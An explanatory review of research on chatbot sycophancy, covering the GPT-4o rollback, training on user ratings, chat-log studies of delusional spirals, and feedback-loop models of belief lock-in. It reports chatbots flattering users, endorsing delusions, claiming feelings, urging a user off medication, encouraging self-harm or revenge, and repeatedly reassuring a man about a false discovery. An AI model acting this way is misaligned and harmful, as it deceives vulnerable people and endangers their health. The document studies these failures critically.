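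OpenAI promised to treat problems with hallucination, deception or personality as possible reasons to stop a release, even when A/B tests looked good. It would also add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. It promised to announce even small updates. It had said little about this one because it expected the effect to be subtle.

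In its first post, the company had also said it would weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily. That would help if people came to regret flattering answers. But long-term satisfaction is difficult to measure, and a substitute such as return visits may also reward flattery. Cheng and colleagues' participants said they were more likely to return to a chatbot that took their side. Meta chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week. In *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) recommend instead measuring outcomes such as regret and progress towards a person's goals. They acknowledge that this requires follow-up and produces far less data than judgments made during a chat.

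### How much of the change came from the thumbs

OpenAI said that user feedback, such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, can sometimes favour more agreeable answers and had "likely" amplified the shift towards sycophancy. It said that each of the changes "may have played a part". It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that this was generally true.

*The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, is more definite than OpenAI was. It reports that OpenAI attributed the problem to overtraining on short-term feedback, specifically thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This combines a phrase from OpenAI's first post with a detail from its second and leaves out the other changes. The article also says that testers were told to focus on tone and style, whereas OpenAI said only that some testers were more concerned about these.

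Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, understood the second post to mean that OpenAI had never used a reward based on thumbs before. He thought including such data at all was "risky", because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong. But the first post describes thumbs as something OpenAI already used to teach its models. OpenAI may have used thumbs in some other way earlier and only made them a separate reward in April.

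To measure how much the thumbs ratings contributed, OpenAI would have to train the same model with and without them and compare how often each version endorsed users' mistakes. No public experiment has done this. Meta's experiment with hearts comes closest, since its three chatbots differed only in the weight given to users' reactions, but it tested a different signal and looked mainly at tone, helpfulness and safety. OpenAI trained GPT-4o on users' ratings, released a more sycophantic model and considered the ratings a likely cause, but the public evidence doesn't show how much they contributed.

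### What happened to GPT-4o afterwards

In November 2025, Kashmir Hill and Jennifer Valentino-DeVries published a New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, based on interviews with current and former employees. It reported that people who received the April update in the A/B test were more likely to return to ChatGPT daily, and that the team responsible for the chatbot's behaviour had found the new version too eager to validate users and had discussed its sycophancy before the release. This goes further than OpenAI's statement that some testers felt something was slightly off. By both accounts, OpenAI gave the favourable numbers more weight than the concerns.

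The rollback removed the April update but left an earlier GPT-4o in use, and some people became strongly attached to it. When OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users protested, and the company soon restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. It retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, saying that only about 0.1% of users still chose it each day. By then, press reports had linked GPT-4o to cases of delusion, and plaintiffs had alleged the same link in lawsuits against OpenAI.

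Anderson and colleagues note that users complained when ChatGPT was too affirming and again when it became cold, though the two complaints may have come from different people. The complaints about coldness show that a company can lose goodwill by changing a model that some users love, even if the change makes it more accurate. They don't prove that users wanted sycophancy, since someone may miss a familiar tone, or a character they had built up over months, without wanting the chatbot to endorse mistakes.

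### User feedback as a secondary signal

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a more cautious use of user feedback at Meta. It covers 15 successive versions of a model for social chat with invented characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The main reward came from trained annotators' preferences, because data from users remained noisy even after extensive filtering. The researchers tried to predict five user signals: hearts, thumbs-up, thumbs-down, written comments, and whether the person continued the conversation within ten minutes. They ended up using only two, thumbs-up and continuing, and only to select good example answers for the model to learn from. They say that how to use such signals effectively in reinforcement learning is an open research question.

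Users' behaviour still had a large influence because the whole process was meant to increase engagement. Annotators ranked answers by how engaging they were, and Meta ran week-long A/B tests to see whether people used each new version more. Seven of the eight versions it released to the public did better than the version they were tested against. Even if a company keeps clicks out of the reward, users' reactions can still shape the model if the company keeps the versions that people use most.

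The exception, version 12, shows the danger of optimising too hard. A reward model based on users' conversations scored it above the previous version in 70.7% of comparisons, an unusually high figure, while one based on internal conversations did so in only 43.7%. Real users' depth of engagement fell by 2.9%, and the model had begun to overuse emoji. Nie and colleagues now treat a rate above 65% as a warning that the model has learned to score well with the reward model instead of satisfying users.

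That limit protects against changes that users dislike. If a new version became more popular by agreeing with people's mistakes, the reward models' scores and the engagement figures could all rise, and the warning would never appear.

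## What do records of real conversations show?

Experiments can measure how one answer changes a belief, and simulations can follow a belief through many rounds, but neither involves a person who talks to a chatbot every day for months. To study such people, some researchers have collected the chat logs of a few who came to harm. Others have used software to search more than a million ordinary conversations for signs of distorted belief.

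### Two cases reported by the New York Times

Eugene Torres, a 42-year-old accountant in Manhattan, had used ChatGPT for spreadsheets and legal advice before he asked it about the theory that our world is a computer simulation. Kashmir Hill reported in the New York Times in June 2025 that ChatGPT told him he was one of the "Breakers", souls placed in false systems to wake them from within. When Torres told it which medicines he was taking, it advised him to give up his sleeping pills and anti-anxiety medication. It also told him to have little contact with other people, and he followed both pieces of advice.

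Torres eventually suspected that ChatGPT was lying and confronted it. ChatGPT replied that it had lied to him and manipulated him, had done the same to twelve other people, and was now reforming itself. He believed this confession, which fitted his new suspicion just as the earlier answers had fitted his old belief. When Hill wrote about him, he still thought he was talking to a sentient machine.

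In August 2025, Hill and Dylan Freedman reported in the New York Times on Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter near Toronto who had asked ChatGPT to explain pi that May. When Brooks made a remark about how mathematics describes the world, ChatGPT praised it as insightful. Over the next three weeks and about 300 hours of conversation, the two developed what ChatGPT presented as a new kind of mathematics. ChatGPT told Brooks that his discovery could break the encryption that protects online communication and urged him to warn the authorities. Brooks asked more than 50 times whether any of this was real, and ChatGPT reassured him.

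Brooks finally described the theory to Google's Gemini, which put the chance of it being true close to zero. He then confronted ChatGPT, which said the discovery was not real. The reporters later had Gemini and Claude continue Brooks's conversation with ChatGPT from several points, and both answered much as ChatGPT had. Gemini may therefore have rated the theory so unlikely because its own conversation with Brooks did not include ChatGPT's weeks of agreement.

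### The logs of 19 users

Finding which behaviours recur requires comparing several cases. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed the logs of 19 people who had reported psychological harm from using chatbots. Some answered a public survey, and others came through journalists or the Human Line Project, a support group for people harmed in this way. The researchers left out logs that were not in English, were hard to process or showed no evidence of delusions.

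The remaining logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Half of the conversations had 14 messages or fewer, but the longest had 5,067. The model was GPT-4o for 81% of the messages where the researchers could identify it. Nine of the 19 users discussed pseudoscientific theories such as faster-than-light travel, and nine discussed whether the AI was sentient. One user came to believe they had invented a way to see into the future after the chatbot explained some physics wrongly. Another began by writing fiction with the chatbot and ended up believing it was a sentient version of one of the characters. One of the 19 users died by suicide.

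After reading samples of the logs, Moore and colleagues defined 28 codes, each for one kind of behaviour by the user or the chatbot. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, read every message along with the three before it and scored from 0 to 10 how well each code applied. A message counted as showing a behaviour if it scored at least 7, or at least 9 for some codes, including those about violence and self-harm. To check Gemini's labels, the researchers labelled 560 messages themselves. The table shows the share of chatbot messages with each behaviour, averaged over users. It also shows how often most human raters agreed when Gemini flagged a message in the check.

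| What the chatbot did | Share of its messages | Flagged messages confirmed by people |
|---|---|---|
| Praised the user or endorsed their views | 65.0% | 15 of 18 |
| Gave the user or the conversation grand significance | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
| Claimed abilities it did not have | 36.7% | 5 of 14 |
| Summarised what the user had said | 36.3% | 3 of 9 |
| Endorsed a delusion | 29.4% | 9 of 12 |
| Claimed or implied feelings or consciousness | 21.2% | 13 of 14 |
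| Dismissed evidence against the user's belief | 2.7% | none flagged |

The figures for praise, delusions and claims of consciousness are fairly reliable, but the one for grand significance is not. If only 4 in 13 flagged messages were labelled correctly, the true share would be closer to 12% than 37.5%. The check is too small to give a corrected figure, and the human raters often disagreed about this label.

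Moore and colleagues also combined several codes into a measure of sycophancy. One passage of their paper reports sycophancy in more than 80% of chatbot messages, and another reports it in more than 70%. Both figures are high partly because the measure counts summaries of what the user said, which a good listener also gives, and praise that may be deserved. The chatbots endorsed a delusion in 29.4% of their messages, which is better evidence that they went along with false beliefs. That is almost twice the rate for users, who endorsed delusions in 15.5% of their own messages.

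### What came before and after

The researchers also examined which behaviours followed one another. In the three messages after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express romantic interest itself and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. The usual rate is the average over all the logs, including long discussions of physics, so part of the increase may only show that romantic messages occur in romantic conversations. Comparing messages within the same conversation would better test whether the user's message prompted the reply.

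After messages expressing romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot, the rest of the conversation was more than twice as long as after other messages at the same relative position. After the chatbot claimed to be sentient, the rest was more than 50% longer. These behaviours may keep people talking, but people who are already deeply involved may also be more likely to prompt them. The calculation did not adjust for differences between users, some of whom wrote far more than others.

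Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages and thoughts of violence against others in 82, all of which the researchers checked by hand. When users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. When users expressed thoughts of violence, it discouraged violence in only 16.7% of cases. The paper gives the share in which the chatbot encouraged violence as a third in some places and 17% in another.

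These percentages do not describe how chatbots generally respond to people in crisis. Only three users sent more than four messages about suicide or self-harm, and only two sent more than four about violence. Gemini alone labelled most of the replies, and when people checked ten that it had flagged as facilitating violence, they confirmed only three. But such failures did occur, and the paper quotes a reply that encouraged a user to take revenge on employees of an AI company.

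### Does the chatbot lead or follow?

The logs might show a user's delusion growing by itself while the chatbot echoes it, or the user and the chatbot might be reinforcing each other. *Technological folie à deux* argues for the second explanation, which it calls bidirectional belief amplification. A folie à deux is a delusion that two people share and reinforce in each other. The chatbot version is a conversation loop in which the user's delusion grows stronger with each supportive reply. The paper does not assume that the chatbot believes anything, only that it can respond as if it did.

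To illustrate this, the researchers ran 300 simulated conversations between GPT-4o-mini and artificial users. Paranoia on either side increased paranoia on the other. The simulations show how readily GPT-4o-mini adapted to a paranoid user, but not how real people respond, because software also wrote the users' messages.

Mehta and colleagues looked for the same pattern in real logs, from a sample of 19 people collected in the same project. In their statistical model, every message that endorses a delusion makes later ones more likely to do so, with an effect that fades over time. After k more turns by the speaker it influences, a message still adds

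β × e^(−λk)

to the log-odds that this speaker endorses a delusion. Here β is the initial strength of the influence and λ is how fast it fades. Influence can run from user to chatbot, from chatbot to user, and from each speaker's earlier messages to their own later ones. The last column below shows the accumulated influence of all earlier messages, averaged over the logs.

| Direction of influence | Initial strength (β) | Turns until it halves | Average accumulated influence |
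|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User to user's own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot to its own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

A user's delusional message strongly affected the chatbot's next reply, but the effect was almost gone a few turns later. The chatbot's effect on the user started weaker but lasted longer. The chatbot's effect on itself averaged 1.09 in log-odds, which means its earlier delusional messages roughly tripled the odds that its next one would be delusional. This may be why Brooks's repeated questions failed, since ChatGPT answered each one with its earlier assurances still in the context.

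Mehta and colleagues then removed the chatbot's influence on the user from the model. This version fitted the logs much worse (p < .001), so the chatbot's messages helped predict what the user would say next, even after allowing for what the user had said before. This counts against the view that the chatbot only echoed the user.

But it doesn't rule that view out, because one thing can predict another without influencing it. Suppose a user hints at a delusion, and the software that labels messages misses the hint. The chatbot's reply echoes the delusion, and the user then states it openly. The reply predicts the user's next message, but the user had already begun to express the delusion. Such misses must have occurred, since the software found only about 80% of the user messages that human raters considered delusional. A sleepless night could also make a user's messages more delusional for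 hours, which would make the chatbot's replies more delusional too. The researchers acknowledge that their method cannot rule out such hidden causes. A proper experiment would mean trying to deepen people's delusions, which would be unethical.

### A search through 1.5 million conversations

The logs of people who came to harm can't show how common such conversations are. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) estimates their frequency from 1.5 million conversations that consumers had with Anthropic's Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic. To protect privacy, language models processed the conversations and the researchers saw only ratings and summaries.

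A small model first filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest for several risks, including "reality distortion potential", the risk that a conversation would leave the user with false beliefs. Failing to correct a mistaken statistic counted as mild, validating a questionable belief as moderate, and confirming a delusion or supplying fabricated information as severe. Marta's conversation about her painkiller would probably have counted as moderate.

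Severe cases made up 0.076% of conversations, about one in 1,300. The researchers also looked for signs that a user had adopted a false belief, such as thanking Claude for opening their eyes or acting on a conspiracy theory. They found these in 0.048% of conversations, about one in 2,100. Most of these users expressed no regret.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues think 0.048% is probably a lower bound, because people can be misled without showing it in the same conversation. But rating errors could also make the figure too high. If Opus wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 2,000, those mistakes alone would produce a rate of 0.05%. The researchers report that over 95% of Opus's ratings fell within one level of a human rating. That is a loose standard on a four-level scale, because a model that rated every conversation mild would meet it for all but the severe cases. The study is therefore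 good evidence that severe distortion is rare in Claude's conversations, but it doesn't give a precise rate.

The summaries also suggest that the distortion most often happened when Claude validated what the user already believed, or confidently answered questions nobody could answer, such as what another person was secretly thinking. Claude seldom invented facts outright. Users usually sought this validation and built on it, and in most groups of similar conversations the distortion grew as the exchange continued. In one group, Claude treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof of organised surveillance, while users repeatedly asked whether they were crazy.

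The researchers also rated how far users handed over moral judgments and personal decisions to Claude. Across all three risks, the rate of moderate or severe cases was about 8% in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, 5% in those about health, and below 1% in those about software development. Software accounted for about 40% of use, so the overall rates are a poor measure of the risk for people who talk to Claude about their health or relationships.

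### How users rated the distorted conversations

The researchers applied the same method to more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share of thumbs-up ratings was above average for conversations with moderate or severe reality distortion potential, and for those in which users appeared to have adopted a false belief. It was below average when users had acted on Claude's advice against their own values, often with signs of regret.

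This is the closest real-world evidence that people reward a chatbot for misleading them, and it fits the idea that they don't notice. But each user rated only the conversation they had, so nobody knows how the same people would have rated a tactful correction, and the result does not establish a positive reward tilt. The average conversations used for comparison also include many in which Claude failed at a task, which could lower their rate, although the pattern was similar across subjects.

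A further test suggests that Anthropic's own training signal did not favour harmful answers the way users did. The researchers wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited Claude to mislead users or take over their judgments and decisions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced 32 answers to each, and a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers chose among them. The rate of harmful choices changed little when the reward model had more answers to choose from. It therefore did not strongly favour such answers, but it didn't protect against them either.

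The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe risks rose over the year, with a sharp increase around June 2025. Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 had come out shortly before, but a new model alone would not explain a rise that took several months. Sharma, McCain and colleagues suggest that users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or that different people were leaving ratings. For example, if newer models fail at fewer ordinary tasks, fewer people complain about them, and emotional conversations make up more of the ratings.

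### How many users show signs of psychosis or mania?

OpenAI published its own estimates on 27 October 2025 in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*. About 0.07% of users active in a given week, and 0.01% of messages, showed possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania, according to the passage quoted in Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis*. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000 people a week. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports that about 0.15% of users, or 1.2 million people, showed signs of suicidal thinking, and the same share showed signs of emotional dependence. It also reports that OpenAI called the numbers rough and said the categories overlap.

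The figure of 560,000 counts everyone whose messages showed possible signs, whatever the cause, so it doesn't measure how many people ChatGPT made ill. Delusional beliefs are fairly common in the general population, as Mehta and colleagues point out, and people who have them also use chatbots. To learn whether ChatGPT adds to the number, researchers would need to know the rate among similar people who don't use it, or who use a less agreeable version. OpenAI could make the second comparison with its own records by checking whether the signs became more common among users who received the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025.

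In August 2026, Au Yeung and colleagues still cited OpenAI's estimates, but noted that nobody outside the company had validated them. OpenAI's 0.07% and Anthropic's 0.076% are similar by coincidence. OpenAI's figure is a share of users and concerns their state of mind, whereas Anthropic's is a share of conversations and concerns what the chatbot might lead someone to believe.

### Did the chatbots cause the delusions?

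*Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes Moore as saying that chatbots "seem to encourage, or at least play a role in" delusional spirals. Moore is right to be cautious, because his team studied only people who had both reported harm and shown delusions. If chatbots praise everyone in 65% of their messages, including the many users who stay well, the amount of praise cannot explain why these 19 people became deluded. Comparing them with people who used chatbots just as heavily without harm would show which behaviours were unusual.

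Some users may also have been ill already. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analysed 185 reports of harm, 95 from users themselves and the rest from relatives, partners and others. Previous mental illness appeared in 32.4% of the reports and previous psychosis in 5.9%. Hill and Freedman's newspaper accounts described Torres and Brooks as having no history of such illness. A known psychotic illness therefore does not seem to be necessary for these harms, but a first episode of psychosis may happen to begin while someone is using a chatbot. People may also leave past illness out of a report.

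The reports are less clear about what the chatbots did. The researchers judged that delusions were present in 102 cases, and found that the chatbot had validated the belief in 50 of them. The other reports may have left out such validation, since few people describe a chatbot's replies in detail. But some delusions may also have grown without much agreement from the chatbot.

Technology has long supplied the content of delusions. Moore and colleagues cite a 1919 paper about patients with schizophrenia who believed that an "influencing machine" controlled them through invisible wires. Radio and television later played similar roles without necessarily causing the illness. Unlike these, a chatbot answers and can add new details to the belief. But therapists often find that contradicting a delusion doesn't weaken it. If agreeing with it doesn't change it either, a sycophantic chatbot may be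 no worse than an honest one for someone who is already deluded. It could still do harm earlier, while the person has doubts and is asking for a second opinion, as Brooks did.

Researchers can test the chatbot's half of the exchange without putting anyone at risk. *DelusionEval* (2026) takes 677 conversation histories from real transcripts and measures whether other models, given the same history, continue with behaviours linked to delusional spirals. This can separate the effect of the model from the effect of the user's words, but it can't show what the user would have believed after a different reply.

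Court cases may eventually add evidence, because they can reveal internal company documents and complete chat logs. In November 2025, two legal organisations filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI, including one on behalf of Brooks. The allegations included delusions, dependency and suicide. These are one side's claims and do not show that ChatGPT caused the harm. They also draw on some of the same events as the press reports, so they should not count as additional cases.

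### Is it a distinct condition?

"AI psychosis" is a popular label, not a recognised diagnosis, and some clinicians consider it misleading. Psychosis can include hallucinations and disorganised thinking as well as delusions, but the reported cases consist mostly of delusions. Moore and colleagues therefore use the term "AI delusions". Au Yeung and colleagues prefer "AI-associated psychosis", which indicates a link without implying that AI causes the psychosis.

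They set out a case for recognising a separate condition. With recognition, doctors might ask new patients about chatbots more often, researchers could agree on what counts as a case, and health authorities could keep records of harm, as they do for the side effects of medicines. The symptoms also seem unusual. People with long-standing psychotic disorders often withdraw from social contact, but the reported users withdrew from other people while becoming intensely sociable with the chatbot. In earlier delusions about technology, the machine did not help to develop the delusion.

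The first argument against a formal diagnosis is that the evidence is thin. Most of it consists of press stories and single case reports, which a diagnosis could make look like an established illness. Existing diagnoses may already be adequate, since a psychiatrist can record heavy chatbot use as something that triggered or prolonged an episode. A new label might also add to stigma and draw attention away from other harms, such as worsening eating disorders.

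For now, the objections to a new diagnosis are stronger. Doctors can ask about chatbot use and authorities can collect reports without one, and it isn't yet known which features set these cases apart. Au Yeung and colleagues listed recurring patterns, including deference to the chatbot and escalating use, but some items come from their own clinical thinking, and they say nobody has established how often the patterns occur.

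## Can the loop spread errors across a whole population?

Each person in these logs had a separate delusion that grew in their own conversations. The training loop could spread an error to many more people, because everyone who uses the product gets the same model. If the model makes a common mistake slightly more often than the raters did, its users may start to make it more often too, and their judgments then help train the next model.

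The error grows only if a full round of the loop enlarges it. If a round turns a 3-point bias into a 4-point one, and later rounds also enlarge it, the bias keeps growing. If people pick up so little of the model's bias that only 2 points remain after a round, the bias fades, even though the model exaggerated it.

### One round with sad and happy faces

Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, measured one such round in the laboratory. Fifty people saw sets of 12 faces, each set for half a second, and judged whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Half of the sets were more sad, but people answered "more sad" slightly more than half the time. The researchers trained an image-recognition algorithm on these 5,000 answers. A new group of 50 people then did the task and saw the algorithm's answer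 after giving their own.

In a parallel chain, people replaced the algorithm. They studied the first group's answers, then judged new sets. Another new group saw their judgments.

| Share of sets judged "more sad" (correct: 50%) | Chain with an algorithm | Chain with people only |
|---|---|---|
| First group | 53.1% | 53.1% (same people) |
| Algorithm or people who learned from the first group | 65.3% | 54.8% |
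| New group, before seeing those judgments | 49.9% | 50.6% |
| New group, while seeing those judgments | 56.3% | 51.5% |

The last row counts only the answers people gave before they saw the other judgment of the same set, so the rise to 56.3% isn't simple copying. The percentage also grew with exposure, from 50.7% in the first of six blocks to 61.4% in the last. In the people-only chain, the difference between 50.6% and 51.5% could easily be chance.

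The algorithm exaggerated the bias because it learned from unreliable answers. The first group was right only 63% of the time. When Glickman and Sharot retrained the algorithm on almost perfect answers with a 3-point bias, its bias stayed at 3 points. When they used random answers with the same 3-point bias, it classified every set as "more sad". If 53% of answers are "sad" and nothing in the pictures predicts which, always guessing "sad" matches 53% of them, while guessing "sad" 53% of the time matches only 0.53² + 0.47², or 50.2%. An algorithm trained to match as many answers as possible will therefore always guess "sad". Similarly, strong optimisation pressure can turn raters' mild preference for agreement into near-constant endorsement.

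People also gave more weight to an answer when they thought it came from an AI. When the researchers presented the algorithm as another person, the new group's "more sad" answers reached only 55.3% in the last block. When they presented people's answers as an algorithm's, the share of "more sad" answers rose from 49.0% to 54.6%, while similar answers correctly labelled as human had no clear effect. But in Cheng and colleagues' experiment on quarrels, the label made no difference to how much a reply swayed people.

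In another task, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were going to the right. Their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points when they worked with an algorithm that was always correct. When the algorithm overestimated by about 25 points, their own average overestimate rose from 0.6 to 2.7 points. They believed the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, but both had equally large effects. Improvements can last as they pass from person to person. In *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025), groups that had included machines still earned more than all-human groups after four generations of learners.

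None of the systems in Glickman and Sharot's main experiments was a chatbot. The algorithms in the dots task followed fixed rules, and the only widely used product was Stable Diffusion, which makes images from text. In the study, 85% of its pictures of financial managers showed white men. People who saw such pictures then picked a white man as the most likely financial manager 38.2% of the time, up from 32.4% beforehand. Among people who saw abstract patterns instead, the share barely changed.

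The experiments also stopped after one round, before anyone trained a second algorithm on the new group's answers, so they can't show that the bias would have kept growing. Glickman and Sharot did not test how long the bias lasted either. People working alone tended to lose their bias with practice. The first group's "more sad" answers fell from 56.7% in the first block to 51.9% in the later ones.

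### Counting the same opinion twice

An error can also grow without an algorithm that exaggerates it. Suppose Marta and two other users are undecided about the painkiller, and each finds a different misleading clue that makes harm look twice as likely as safety. If the clues are independent, together they justify odds of 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 to 1 in favor of harm. A model that learns from all three users gives Marta these odds. She should adopt them, since they already include her clue. But she treats the model as an outside source and counts her clue again, multiplying 8 to 1 by 2 to 1 to get 16 to 1.

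The other two users do the same. The next model treats their three opinions as independent and gets 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 to 1. Each user then counts the old clue again and reaches 8,192 to 1, although nobody has learned anything new.

Marta then reads evidence that is 100 times as likely if the painkiller is safe as if it is harmful. This would have reduced her belief in harm to about 7% if her odds had been 8 to 1 in favor of harm, but at 8,192 to 1 she remains almost 99% sure that the painkiller is harmful.

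In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) worked out when this kind of double counting leads to lock-in, where a belief becomes dominant and so entrenched that contrary evidence hardly affects it. In their mathematical model, N − 1 users and one AI adviser try to estimate an unknown number. In every round, each user makes a new, imprecise measurement and combines all of their measurements so far with the adviser's latest estimate. The adviser learns from the users' overall beliefs, including what they took from the adviser.

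Two weights describe how much they trust each other. The adviser gives each user's belief a weight of λ₁, and users give the adviser's belief a weight of λ₂. A weight of 1 means accepting the other's stated confidence in full, and a weight of 0.5 means treating it as half as much evidence. Lock-in occurs if

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

The condition comes from following one unit of evidence around the loop. A user's unit adds λ₁ units to the adviser's confidence, which adds λ₁λ₂ units to the confidence of each of the N − 1 users, or (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ in total. If the total is more than 1, each trip around the loop returns more confidence than went in, so confidence grows exponentially. New measurements arrive only at a steady rate, so they soon have almost no influence, and the early measurements determine where the group ends up. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group then has no chance of settling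 on the true value, whereas it is certain to settle there eventually if the total is 1 or less.

The painkiller example has three users and both weights are 1, so the product is 3. If both weights were 0.5, the product would be 0.75, and Marta's odds would level off at 16 to 1. She would still be more confident than the clues justify, but new evidence could change her mind.

Qiu and colleagues call the condition fairly weak, because with 100 users it holds whenever both weights are above 0.1. But this assumes the weights don't depend on the number of users. If the adviser averages opinions instead of adding them up, each of 100 users has a weight of 0.01, and the product is λ₂. Lock-in then requires users to treat the adviser's belief as stronger evidence than the adviser claims it is. Qiu and colleagues also note that people tend to trust each member less as a group grows. Nobody has measured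 either weight for a real chatbot.

In the proof, any value other than the exact truth counts as false. The group might therefore settle on a number that is only slightly wrong, because the early errors of 100 independent users would largely cancel out. A popular misconception is more dangerous because most people err in the same direction, but the model leaves out such shared errors.

### Simulated groups and real conversations

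Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with written opinions. The language model GPT-4.1-Nano played 100 users and an authority, which read all their opinions and sent back a summary. The users then revised their views, with instructions on how far to trust the authority. The four topics came from a Reddit debate forum and included whether population decline would benefit future generations. On a scale from 0 to 1 between two extreme positions, the groups for all four topics ended up close to 0.1 or 0.9. In one group, opinions that had been split between two camps were almost identical after 200 rounds.

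These topics are matters of opinion, so the simulation shows a loss of variety, not the spread of a false belief. Simulated users also may not change their minds as people do. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) compared six language models with 391 people who had read Reddit comments and revised their views. When the models were given a person's real starting view, five of the six had no consistent bias in one direction, though the size of their errors varied widely from person to person. Pohl and colleagues consider such simulations unreliable without realistic starting views. Qiu and colleagues took their starting opinions from Reddit, but after the first round each new opinion built on a simulated one.

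For evidence from real users, the researchers analyzed WildChat, a dataset of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with GPT models over a year. They expected the ideas in users' messages to become less varied over time, and the decline to speed up whenever a newly trained version replaced an old one. They arranged concepts from the conversations in a tree, with related ones close together, and measured variety by how far apart two randomly chosen concepts tended to be. The main analysis covered concepts related to morality, politics or religion.

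The results were mixed. Over the year, variety fell in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5 Turbo. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three version changes that could be studied, but the result for one of them was unclear on several other measures. In an analysis that followed the heaviest users individually and adjusted for differences between them, version changes appeared to reduce variety on all six measures, but only two of these results were statistically significant.

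Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and say they don't know why the drops occurred. A new version may be better at some tasks, which could change what people ask about. They also don't know whether OpenAI trained the new versions on these conversations, though they argue that this doesn't matter if WildChat's users resemble ChatGPT's users in general. The larger problem is that variety doesn't measure accuracy, since many people might start asking about the same election and all hold correct beliefs about it.

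### Other sources of information

Marta can also ask a pharmacist or read the leaflet in the box. Such sources could stop an error from spreading, but they aren't always enough. The users in Qiu and colleagues' mathematical model keep making their own measurements, yet they still lock in when they and the adviser trust each other too much. Outside evidence protects people if it leads them to give the chatbot less weight.

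Some of these sources may also shrink as people turn to chatbots. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) assesses an economic model in which AI erodes the knowledge people share. It cites a 25% fall in public knowledge sharing on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. But the paper doesn't present a collapse of shared knowledge as inevitable, and it points to a long history of similar warnings.

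Other people may help preserve a range of ideas. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites an experiment by Shiiku and colleagues in which networks of AI systems lost variety as they revised stories, while networks that included people kept a better balance between variety and creativity. In *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2026), Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues had groups of 25 choose and revise statements on a divisive topic over eight rounds. Groups that were half human and half AI ended up less polarised than groups of only humans or only AIs. Gaubert and colleagues call the finding preliminary. Lower polarisation also does not necessarily mean fewer false beliefs, since a group whose members all held the same false view would not be polarised.

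### Competing models

People can also choose between chatbots from several companies, but this should limit the spread of errors only if the models make different ones. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast the answers to 568 yes-or-no questions with known outcomes. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell together perfectly. Spiro concludes that the three behave like a single model with some noise.

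That conclusion is too strong, because the measure would find high correlations even between forecasters with little in common. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Two forecasters who always answer close to 50% will both be about 0.5 too low whenever the outcome is yes and about 0.5 too high whenever it is no. The similarity of models' creative answers is also disputed. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that much of the reported similarity arises because the models are answering the same prompt. Some similarity remained after they allowed for this, and they leave open how serious it is.

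Spiro also looked for signs that people had absorbed the models' errors, using 179 questions on the forecasting website Metaculus that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. The website's combined forecasts moved towards the models' answers, but not clearly more than they would have if people were simply getting closer to the truth. This is only weak evidence that errors don't spread, because the study had just a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, and Metaculus forecasters are unusually skilled. The later forecasts also dated from early 2023, before any of the three models existed.

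Competition between AI companies could create separate loops for different groups. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) starts from an earlier experiment in which Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats more likely to choose Claude. If each company trains on its own users' feedback, the models could drift apart politically and attract even more distinct audiences.

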